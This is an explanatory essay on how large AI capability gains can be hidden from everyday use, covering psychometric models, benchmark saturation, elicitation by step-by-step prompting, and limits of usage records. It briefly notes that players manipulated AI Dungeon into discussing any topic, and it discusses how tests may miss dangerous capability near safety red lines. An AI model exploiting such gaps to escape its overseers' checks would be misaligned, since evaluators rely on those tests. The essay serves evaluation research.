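# How large gains in AI capability are detected when everyday use no longer shows them

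## Why a large gain can leave everyday results unchanged

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose programs. The same model can draft emails, explain tax rules, write software and work on mathematics. Today's most capable models, known as frontier models, already do most everyday jobs well. A new version can therefore be far stronger than the old one and still give much the same answer when asked for a summary or a polite letter, so detecting the gain requires other evidence.

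AI capability can improve without a bigger model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computing power while the model is in use. A model's capabilities may therefore grow after its developer has finished building it.

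*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The framework distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (using it successfully). *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a testable definition, in which a model has a capability if its average result, over many questions and many ways of asking, stays clearly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording.

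A latent capability is something a model can do with suitable prompting, tools, effort or light training, but does not show in normal use. *The Master Key Hypothesis* defines the term more narrowly and treats any ability that needs explicit training as absent. The broader definition suits safety questions better, since someone with access to a model's parameters can train it a little further. Ordinary usage means the everyday requests that users and businesses send to a released model. It shows how well the model performs on the tasks people happen to give it, and a gap between that performance and what the model can do is called capability overhang.

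### The item-response curve

Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has a standard tool for separating how able a test-taker is from how hard the questions are. In its simplest form, which goes back to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P(success) is the probability that the model completes the task. The model's ability and the task's difficulty are numbers on the same scale, so one can be subtracted from the other. The expression exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, whatever the task. The graph of P(success) against ability is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

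*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applies this formula to AI by treating each language model as one examinee. A fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that together best explain a table of right and wrong answers.

Suppose a model starts with an ability of 0 and its successor reaches 2, which multiplies the odds of success on every task by about 7.4. On a task 6 units easier than the starting ability, success rises from 99.75% to 99.97%. Someone who sends ten such requests a day would see a failure about every forty days with the old model and about every three hundred days with the new one, and few people keep count for that long. On a task 1 unit harder than the starting ability, the same gain raises success from 27% to 73%, so a tool that usually failed now usually works.

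This is a ceiling effect. When a model solves nearly every task in a set, better models score the same, so the scores no longer show how much better they are. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and it is saturated when its top models score near the maximum and cannot be told apart statistically. Researchers have tried to measure this with a saturation index.

### Marking errors and changing requests

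The person or program that grades each answer as a success or failure is sometimes wrong. Suppose the grader records a random 3% of outcomes as their opposite. If the true success rate is p, the recorded rate is 0.97p + 0.03(1 − p).

| Task | True success, before and after | Recorded success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units easier than starting ability | 99.75% → 99.97% | 96.8% → 97.0% |
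| 1 unit harder than starting ability | 27% → 73% | 28% → 72% |

Grading errors hardly affect the comparison on the hard task, but they obscure the improvement on the easy one, where nearly all the recorded failures are the grader's mistakes. Out of 10,000 easy requests, the old model truly fails about 25 and the new one about 3, but the log contains roughly 323 failures for the old model and 303 for the new.

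Collecting more records makes it easier to distinguish a real difference from chance, but it doesn't correct the grader's errors. In a sample of 1,000 requests, chance alone moves the count of recorded failures by five or six either way, which hides an expected difference of two between the models. In a million requests, the expected difference is about 2,000 and the chance variation is under 200, so a company with millions of records could detect the difference if the grader's error rate stayed the same. But if that error rate rises from 3.0% to 3.2% between the two models, the new model's recorded success rate is 96.8%, the same as the old model's, and the gain doesn't appear in the data.

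A change in what people ask can also hide a gain, even when the marking is perfect. Suppose users notice that the new model is good and begin to send it harder work, so that one request in a hundred is now the hard task. The overall success rate then falls from 99.75% to 99.70%, even though the model has improved a great deal.

Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus random error that averages out to zero. In *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that scores for AI models also need terms for the phrasing of the question, the model's settings and the surrounding context, each of which can bias results in one direction. Averaging more answers collected under the same conditions does not remove these biases. They conclude that a score is an inference about capability and depends on assumptions that evaluators seldom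 state.

Real tests contain many marking errors. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from astronomy to international law, was for years the usual benchmark for language models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that around 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that does not cheat cannot score much above 93%. Frontier models had all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range narrow enough that the differences could be noise.

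### Which tasks carry the most information

The slope of the item-response curve is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so a small rise in ability raises the success rate by about p(1 − p) times as much. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is also p(1 − p). The Fisher information, which measures how precisely ability can be estimated from one result, is the square of the slope divided by the variance, so it too equals p(1 − p).

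This quantity is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. For the easy task in the example, it is about 0.0025. One attempt at a task that the model solves half the time therefore gives as much information as around a hundred attempts at the easy one. If the grader gets 3% of outcomes wrong, the ratio grows to roughly 1,300, because the errors add noise to the easy task's results, and its success rate barely changes as the model improves.

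In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) also give each question a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply success rises with ability. The information then becomes a²p(1 − p). They simulated a model improving over 50 stages of training and tracked which questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, carried the most information. The most informative questions were very easy at the start and very hard at the end, with little overlap between the two groups. They also found that many questions with low discrimination were mislabelled.

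They then tried matching questions to each model's current ability, using six models with published training snapshots. With ten questions per benchmark, the correlation between training progress and score rose from 0.48 under an earlier selection method to 0.76. These models were small by current standards, but the argument doesn't depend on size. The tasks that best detect progress get harder as models improve, while everyday requests mostly stay the same and so become less informative with each generation of models.

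### Showing "at least" and showing "at most"

If a model completes a task without cheating or luck, it can do that task. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call this a lower bound, meaning evidence that the model is at least that capable. An upper bound, which is evidence that the model is no more capable than some level, is much harder to get.

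The curve shows part of the reason. Suppose a model passes all twenty of a set of equally difficult tasks. If its ability only matched their difficulty, this would happen about once in a million tries, so its ability is almost certainly higher. But a model 4 units above the tasks would pass all twenty 70% of the time, one 6 units above would do so 95% of the time, and one 10 units above would almost always do so, so the result is consistent with all three abilities. Setting both a lower and an upper limit on a model's ability requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it passes. Lee describes this problem with a well-known set of timed programming tasks. Once Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones, the evaluators could hardly put an upper limit on its ability.

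Failures are not conclusive either, because the tester may have used the model poorly. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case from 2024 in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a security benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software around a model that provides tools, memory and the ability to act in several steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The 5% was a correct measurement of the first set-up, but it was far below what the model could do.

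Barnett and Thiergart conclude from this that behavioural tests cannot establish upper bounds on capability at all, because testers have no way to know when elicitation, the deliberate effort to bring out a model's best performance, is complete. That seems too strong as a rule for every purpose. A long, skilled effort that fails is surely better evidence of a limit than an afternoon's attempt. They also allow a lower standard for misuse, where evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out what the model can do, though even this is demanding if the attacker is a state. Bengio and colleagues make the milder claim that results depend so heavily on the prompt and the chosen examples that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something.

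*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses "upper bound" in a second, potentially confusing sense, to mean the best result anyone can get out of AI agents. It recommends running a few long, realistic tasks, since large samples are necessary only for estimating average performance, and letting a person clear obstacles such as a CAPTCHA. In the stricter sense, a success on one of these tasks is still a lower bound on what the agents can do, though a higher and more useful one than an average would give.

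### Where the single number breaks down

The worked example gives the model a single ability, but real models have many, at uneven levels. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged" because, when they wrote, leading systems performed at gold-medal level in mathematics competitions but still miscounted objects in a picture. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia.

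A gain can be just as uneven. If a test covers ten fields equally, every task is 1 unit harder than the model's starting ability, and ability rises by 2 units in only one field, the overall score rises from 27% to 31.5%. A reader could easily attribute that to a minor update, although success in the one field has risen from 27% to 73%. Jo and Wilson describe a version of the formula that represents ability as a list of numbers, weighted differently for each task. This is more realistic but needs more data. Hofmann and colleagues found that both a version of this kind and a single scale across all six of their benchmarks worked less well than a separate scale for each benchmark.

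*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "ability" to mean only performance on a specified benchmark under a specified testing procedure. It also notes that evaluators' estimates of question difficulty are less precise than those of exam boards, because exam boards calibrate questions on large numbers of people, while evaluators may have only tens or hundreds of distinct models.

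The size of a "unit" is also partly a convention, because it depends on the choice of this particular S-curve. A different curve could put the models in the same order but space them differently. Capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into a single score, have the same problem. The claim that a new model is stronger is therefore safer than the claim that it improved twice as much as the last one did.

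### Who needs to notice

Developers have the most immediate need to detect large gains, because they decide whether to release a model, what safeguards to put on it and how closely to guard it against theft. Barnett and Thiergart point out that safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe, often assume that a model probably cannot do harm with a dangerous capability it does not show in testing. A gain that testing misses undermines that argument without anyone knowing. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

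Users have to decide which model to pay for, which jobs to give it and how carefully to check the results. They have mostly decided by trying models on their own work, as *How Do You Measure AI?* in Communications of the ACM described when GPT-4o was OpenAI's strongest model. If the old model already does that work easily, the cheaper model is the right choice for it. But the trial gives no warning of what the stronger model could do on a harder task or when someone else uses it.

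Governments and other outside overseers have to decide when to require tests, restrict a model or prepare for its effects. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early risks useless or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave a society exposed. Overseers also see less than developers do, especially of models that a company uses internally but has not released, since there is no public use of those models to observe.

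## The argument that models can do more than anyone has asked of them

No developer writes down in advance everything a language model will be able to do. The company trains the model to predict text, abilities such as translation or arithmetic come about along the way, and people find them by trying things. This leads to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training produces abilities that nobody listed beforehand.
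2. People learn that a model has an ability only by giving it a task that calls for it.
3. People try few of the possible tasks and prompts, and mostly the kinds they are used to.
4. So at any time a model probably has abilities that nobody has discovered.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) defended the first two premises in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but its skill at a particular task can jump. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with under 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80% right. Bowman (2023) likewise argued in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that many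 important behaviours emerge unpredictably as investment grows. The argument would still hold if these skills improved gradually, as long as nobody knew to look for them.

Ganguli and colleagues wrote that developers may be unaware of most of a model's capabilities even after training it. They gave the example of players manipulating AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, into discussing any topic they liked. In *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, Matuschak quotes a similar story from Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research. During training, OpenAI was surprised to find that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python. After release, the company learned from a user's tweet that the model could also build websites in JavaScript.

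It is hard to deny that models can do more than anyone has asked of them, but a single trivial ability that nobody has tried would be enough to make this true. The serious disagreement is over whether the undiscovered abilities include large and important ones.

### Unused ability and undiscovered ability

People use "capability overhang" for two different gaps. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people, businesses and countries get from them, and points to power users, who use far more computing power than typical users. The newsletter Import AI used the term differently in March 2023, when it wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the newly released GPT-4 could do.

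If a law firm never lets a model draft contracts, anyone can still test whether it is able to. Better products and more practice may close this gap between what models can do and what people use them for. Only undiscovered abilities pose a detection problem, because nobody knows which test to run.

In his essay *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), Benedict Evans says he thinks OpenAI talks about a "capability gap", or unused ability, to avoid saying that it lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that many people want and keep using. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only 5% paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day. Evans argues that a better model may not help people who can't think of anything to do with a chatbot this week, because a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

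Evans is right to be wary of a claim that suits the seller, but that isn't evidence against undiscovered ability. If anything, his figures support the third premise, since people who send a few messages a day explore very little. To answer his suspicion, anyone who says a model could do more if people asked properly should be able to show the same model failing at a task when asked one way and succeeding when asked another.

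### Step-by-step prompting

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of posing a question to a model. Both put several solved examples before the question. The standard examples gave only the answer, while theirs also spelled out the working in a few short sentences. The researchers did not retrain any model.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples. They added one sentence after the question, "Let's think step by step", let the model respond, and used a second prompt to extract the final answer from its response.

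| Model | Test | Change to the prompt | Correct before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI, GPT-3 family) | GSM8K | Worked examples | 15.6% → 46.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| Codex (OpenAI, for programming) | GSM8K | Worked examples | 19.7% → 63.1% | Wei and colleagues |
| PaLM 540B (Google) | GSM8K | Worked examples | 17.9% → 56.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | One added sentence | 10.4% → 40.7% | Kojima and colleagues |
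| text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | One added sentence | 17.7% → 78.7% | Kojima and colleagues |

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and MultiArith contains easier ones that still take several steps.

For some of the puzzles Wei and colleagues used, the worked examples partly taught the model the skill, since, as they acknowledge, the examples already laid out the whole method. It is much harder to argue that Kojima's sentence taught the skill, because it contains no arithmetic and is the same for every question.

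The gain came from writing out the steps before answering. When Wei and colleagues had models produce a row of dots instead, or give the reasoning after the answer, scores stayed about the same. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* offers a simple explanation. If a problem has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets them all right with probability pⁿ. With five steps, raising p from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from 59% to 95%. Working through the steps one at a time makes each easier, but the text that models learn from seldom includes them, so by default models tried to answer directly.

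The trick did not work everywhere. Kojima and colleagues found that it lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. Wei and colleagues found no benefit in small models, and the smallest version of Google's LaMDA dropped from 2.6% to 0.4% on GSM8K. A developer who tried the idea on a small model first would have had good reason to abandon it.

Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. In a side experiment, three of the co-authors each tried to write a prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two failed, and the third's prompt worked perfectly. If the third had not tried, the team would have wrongly recorded that the model couldn't do the task.

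### How late the discovery was

Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before the paper by Wei and colleagues. He takes this as a case of people learning only later that a public model was much more capable than they had thought, and suggests that it may be impossible to test models reliably before release.

The 19-month figure needs two qualifications. The model in the table was not the GPT-3 of 2020. Its training data ran to June 2021, so the original may have had less hidden ability. Some people also knew much earlier. Gwern dates the discovery to July 2020, when users of GPT-3 and AI Dungeon found that the model failed at multiplication if asked directly but could often do it through a made-up dialogue in which a character worked it out step by step. In the discussion of *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a forum post with an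 early example, one participant recalled almost quitting several times before finding prompts that worked.

Hobbyists found the ability within a couple of months, and academics took more than a year longer to measure it properly. Anyone who relied on published scores in the meantime would have missed it. Habit seems to explain part of the delay. Kojima and colleagues remark that researchers assumed hard problems needed solved examples in the prompt, and that Wei's team had not even reported scores without them. The episode shows that testing a model with one style of prompt before release is not enough, though a determined team might still have found what the hobbyists did.

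### How the trick became ordinary behaviour

Better wording soon brought only small gains. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automatic search for better prompts, and its best replacement for Kojima's sentence raised text-davinci-002's score only from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith and from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Other methods still produced large gains. Kojima and colleagues report that PaLM scored 12.5% on GSM8K when asked directly and 43.0% with the added sentence. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one raised the score to 70.1%.

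Developers then began training models on written-out reasoning, which was standard by 2023, according to Gwern. Models trained specially to reason were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), and in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking reasoning models to write out their reasoning brought only marginal gains and took 20% to 80% more time.

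Reasoning can still matter to a model's score even when step-by-step prompting adds little. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* by measuring the score without that prompting in two ways. First, they asked the model for only the final answer. Second, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens (word pieces), which left no room for working. They tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition mathematics, step-by-step prompting added 2.7 percentage points to the first score and 16.0 to the second.

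The difference arose because the model mostly reasoned anyway, writing a long reply to 79% of the questions even when asked for only the answer. If those replies score as well as step-by-step answers, the prompt can improve results only on the other 21% of questions, and 21% of 16.0 is 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 observed. The comparison by Wei and colleagues probably had less of this problem, because their standard prompts included examples with bare answers. Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0% across 29 recent models.

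### Whether much is still hidden

Some people who worry about AI risk think that models can do much more than anyone has asked of them. They point out that when GPT-3 came out, nobody knew about most of the abilities it is now known to have had. People keep finding new abilities in a model for years through better prompts, better scaffolds and study of its internals, yet companies put much more effort into building the next model than into exploring the current one. The strongest models are therefore poorly explored.

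They consider this dangerous because many safety policies depend on red lines, levels of capability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. If testers draw out less than a model can do, the model may be far past a red line by the time a test shows it reaching one. If the company has also published the model's parameters, it cannot take them back. However, research that measures this hidden ability also teaches people how to get more out of every later model.

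The main reply is that companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since GPT-4. In this training, a model attempts many tasks, and the process strengthens whatever led to success. Companies now do so much of it that it has probably drawn out most of the easily reached ability on the kinds of task they train on. Messier work, where success is hard to check automatically, may still lag, but results on the trained tasks give a rough limit on how much ability remains hidden. Suppose a model completes 80% of a set of programming tasks and 50% of some equally difficult office tasks. If better elicitation could at most raise the office score to the programming score, the hidden gap is no more than 30 percentage points.

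That estimate is useful, but it depends on someone's judgment that the two sets of tasks are equally difficult, and the 80% is itself only a lower bound. The ceiling effect also makes the estimate less informative as the model improves. Once the model completes 99% of the programming tasks, the limit for office work is also 99%, which rules out almost nothing. The method can't be applied to an ability that nobody has thought of a test for.

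Supporters of the reply allow for exceptions. Using very large amounts of computing power per question might bring forward abilities otherwise six to twelve months away, but would be too expensive for most uses. Serious effort might also get much more help with biological weapons out of a model than ordinary testing suggests. Their critics add that today's elicitation methods may gradually work less well on more advanced models, and that testers might not notice.

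The two views predict different surprises after a model is released. If a lot of ability is still hidden in every field, outsiders should keep finding simple techniques that produce large gains on existing models, even in mathematics and programming. If reinforcement learning has already drawn out most of that ability, gains in those two fields should be small, and waiting six months for the next model should usually help more than trying to improve the current one. Under this second view, surprises should come mainly from messy work, specialist uses and very expensive runs.

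Events between 2020 and 2022 fit the first prediction. The results from Meincke's and Ariel's teams fit the second, but they concern one famous technique that developers had good reason to build in. They are weak evidence about techniques nobody has thought of, or about messy work, where both sides expect more hidden capability.

It is harder to tell how much of reasoning models' improvement came from abilities that earlier models already had. The earlier models may have had a lot of ability left to draw out after better wording had stopped helping. That follows if, as AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* puts it, models acquire their capabilities in pretraining and later training mainly affects their behaviour. But if reinforcement learning also creates new abilities, the earlier models lacked some of what reasoning models can do.

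A more direct test would be to give a model released a year or more ago today's best prompts, tools and scaffold, and compare it with today's best models. If it came close, its users had been missing much of what it could do. If it stayed far behind, most of the progress since its release was new ability. A long period without anyone finding surprising abilities would be much weaker evidence, because it could also mean that few people were looking for them.

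## What usage records and user impressions show

AI companies keep records of what people ask their models and how the models respond. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so even very rare kinds of request turn up often. These records are useful for tracking changes in how people use AI, but they are a poor way to tell whether a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't.

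### How companies study conversations without reading them

Staff can't read the conversations because of privacy rules and the volume of text, so a model analyses them instead. For the January edition of the Economic Index, its series of usage reports, Anthropic (2026) had its model Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was, how much freedom the user gave the model and whether the model succeeded. Software also groups similar requests, and the analysts work with totals for each group.

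The model that labels the transcripts can make mistakes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and compares the model's labels with automatic logs. In more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code, the logs showed that code had changed. Success is harder to check. A classifier judges from the transcript whether the user got what they wanted, and a stricter measure also requires hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit approval. Anthropic doesn't learn whether anyone went on to use the code.

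To protect privacy, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) left out any cluster with too few customers or actions. But a new ability may first appear in a handful of odd requests, which this rule would exclude. The study also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, and the researchers couldn't reliably group these into whole sessions. They couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered were real, and they suspected that many apparent data thefts were only tests.

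### What people ask for

On individuals' ChatGPT accounts, the leading uses in 2026 were practical guidance, writing and finding information. People were more than twice as likely to ask the model to produce something at work as outside work. The fastest-growing use was multimedia, which reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image model in April. This new capability changed the usage records, but anyone can see when images improve. Most people have no reason to change what they ask when a model gets better at mathematical proofs.

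Claude's users do more programming. In *Learning curves*, the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on its consumer site in February, but personal matters made up 42%, up from 35% in November. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) classified what each conversation produced in chat and in Cowork, an agent for office work. The most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Earlier models could do most of this work reasonably well.

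### OpenAI's measure of the overhang

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tried to measure how much less typical users get from ChatGPT than the heaviest users do. Reasoning models usually write more reasoning steps for harder questions. OpenAI counted the tokens in these steps and called the total "thinking capabilities". It included only people on the $20-a-month Plus plan, so that everyone compared had the same access to reasoning models.

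The typical power user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. They used almost three times as many per message, which suggests that they also sent somewhat more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many tokens as the typical Plus user.

George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's program of partnerships with governments to increase the use of AI, OpenAI for Countries, presented the report as showing how large the overhang had become (*How countries can end the capability overhang*, 2026). But the ratio compares two groups of users with each other, not with the limits of the model. It would still be seven if a new model were twice as capable and everyone kept asking the same things. It would also still be seven if everyone tripled their use, although the overhang would have shrunk. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote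 that the measure doesn't capture the limits of what its tools can do.

The number of tokens used also indicates a task's value or difficulty only roughly. In the June data on Claude, work conversations in higher-paid occupations generally used more tokens. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

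The report establishes that many people explore very little of what the models can do. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the paid version for companies, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis. These figures are good evidence that abilities go unused, but they have little bearing on whether the models have abilities that nobody has discovered.

### What the records miss

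People mostly give AI the tasks they expect it to do well. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, treats this as the most significant limit on what transcripts can reveal about capability. Those expectations come from older models. Someone who saw a model get the company accounts wrong last year may never try again, so there would be no record of a newer model getting them right. Anthropic's February sample came three months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, yet almost all the job tasks in it had appeared in earlier samples. The task categories come from O\*NET, a database of the tasks in each occupation, so a much harder version of an old task may count as the same task.

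Users also miss errors, especially outside their own field. METR's method records a success if the user moves on without complaint. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 30% of its answers and users notice a third of those errors, so the recorded failure rate is 10%. If the next model makes serious errors in only 9% of its answers and users still notice a third, the recorded rate falls to 3%. An improvement of 21 percentage points then looks like one of 7. Users miss even more errors when they lack time to check the output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents wrote.

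Many conversations do not use the strongest model. In Anthropic's June data, Opus, then its most capable widely used class of models, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. If a new Opus model had a success rate 10 percentage points higher, average success would rise by 5.4 points in Claude Code and by 1 point in chat and Cowork.

Safeguards divert some of the requests that would best show a new model's gains. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5, with the same parameters and extra safeguards, went to the public. If a classifier detects a risky topic, such as offensive cybersecurity, Anthropic's apps send the request to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5% of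 sessions on average, but those sessions cover fields where the new model was much stronger. In tests of exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because Opus 4.8 was answering them.

The apps label each answer with the model that wrote it, so an analyst can separate Fable's answers from Opus's. But the labels don't show how Fable would have handled the requests that Opus answered. Later questions are also affected, because the conversation stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Independent testing organisations had the same difficulty, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several could not fully evaluate Fable 5.

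Users can mistake a change in the safeguards for a change in the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then narrowed the block in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in testing. Answers to everyday health questions might well have improved that month, although the model itself had not changed.

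Finally, the mix of tasks keeps changing. Between November 2025 and February 2026, requests on Anthropic's consumer site became slightly simpler. The average US wage for the kind of work people brought fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, and the schooling needed to understand a prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Anthropic had released stronger models in the meantime, but new users were asking about sport and the weather, and programmers were moving to Claude Code. The estimated value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October and April. Someone who looked only at the consumer site might have concluded that people were using Claude for less demanding tasks.

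The ChatGPT data have a similar gap. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) leaves out business and education accounts. It also leaves out Codex, the company's coding agent, which OpenAI says is probably drawing technical work away from ordinary chat.

Analysts can partly correct for differences in the tasks people bring by comparing conversations about the same narrow task. *Learning curves* found that people who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 3 points more often within the same tasks. This method would work less well for comparing models, because people tend to give harder work to the stronger model, which could then have a lower success rate than a weaker one even within a single category.

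### What the records can still reveal

The rarest and longest jobs are more informative than the average job. In Claude Code, the median turn (the time the agent works before it stops) stayed at around 45 seconds in late 2025 and early 2026, and almost every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, a change that was not visible in typical sessions.

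Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. It concludes that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could work more independently than people let them, a difference it calls a "deployment overhang". The conclusion is reasonable, but a smooth curve is weak evidence against a sudden gain in capability. If users take weeks to learn to trust a new model with longer jobs, a sudden gain will look gradual in the records. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, but this is not good evidence that the model had become weaker.

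Records of corrections are also useful if the group of users stays much the same. Among Anthropic staff, human interventions per Claude Code session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Across all users, however, experienced people interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns and new users in about 5%. Experienced users were also more likely to let it work without approving each step, and they stepped in when they saw a problem. A rise in interruptions can therefore mean that people are giving the agent more freedom.

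The kind of work can also change. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while success rates rose. The agent could have been writing better code, but new users could also have come for other kinds of work. The second explanation has some support, because the share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled.

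If success on the hardest 2% of requests rises from 30% to 60% and success on the rest stays the same, the overall average rises by only 0.6 percentage points. Measuring the hardest few percent of requests separately avoids much of this dilution.

### METR's study of 5,305 transcripts

METR had an advantage over most outside researchers because it was studying its own transcripts. Seven of its technical staff produced 5,305 of them with Claude Code in January 2026, and METR used them to estimate how much time the agent had saved.

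For each person and day, METR calculated a time savings factor by dividing the time the work would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI. To estimate the time without AI, METR had GPT-4o summarise what the agent had done, keeping the changes to the code. GPT-5 then identified the parts that had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for them. Failed work and time spent setting up agents counted as zero. METR measured the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several agents were running.

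The factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. METR considers them a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became. The bound applies to the benefit to these seven people, not to the agent's capability. One reason the actual gain may be lower is that people used Claude Code for only part of the day. If someone works four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings, the day's output is 2.5 times what it would have been. People also took on work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pieces of one person's work, such tasks made up about 47% of the time the work was estimated to take without AI.

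The estimates are rough. METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human estimates and found that GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three, more often too high than too low. When several staff members estimated how much time they had saved, they all gave figures below the one from the transcripts. The window method also ignores time spent reading without typing, which may matter a good deal if Wilmers and colleagues are right about how much agents write.

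With errors of this size, METR thinks the method can distinguish savings of 1, 10 and 100 times. It would probably not detect a new model that made people 30% faster. A higher factor may also come from a better way of working. The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. Transcripts are more useful for finding single impressive successes, which METR accepts as real evidence of capability, and for finding kinds of failure that benchmarks leave out.

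### Reports that progress had stopped

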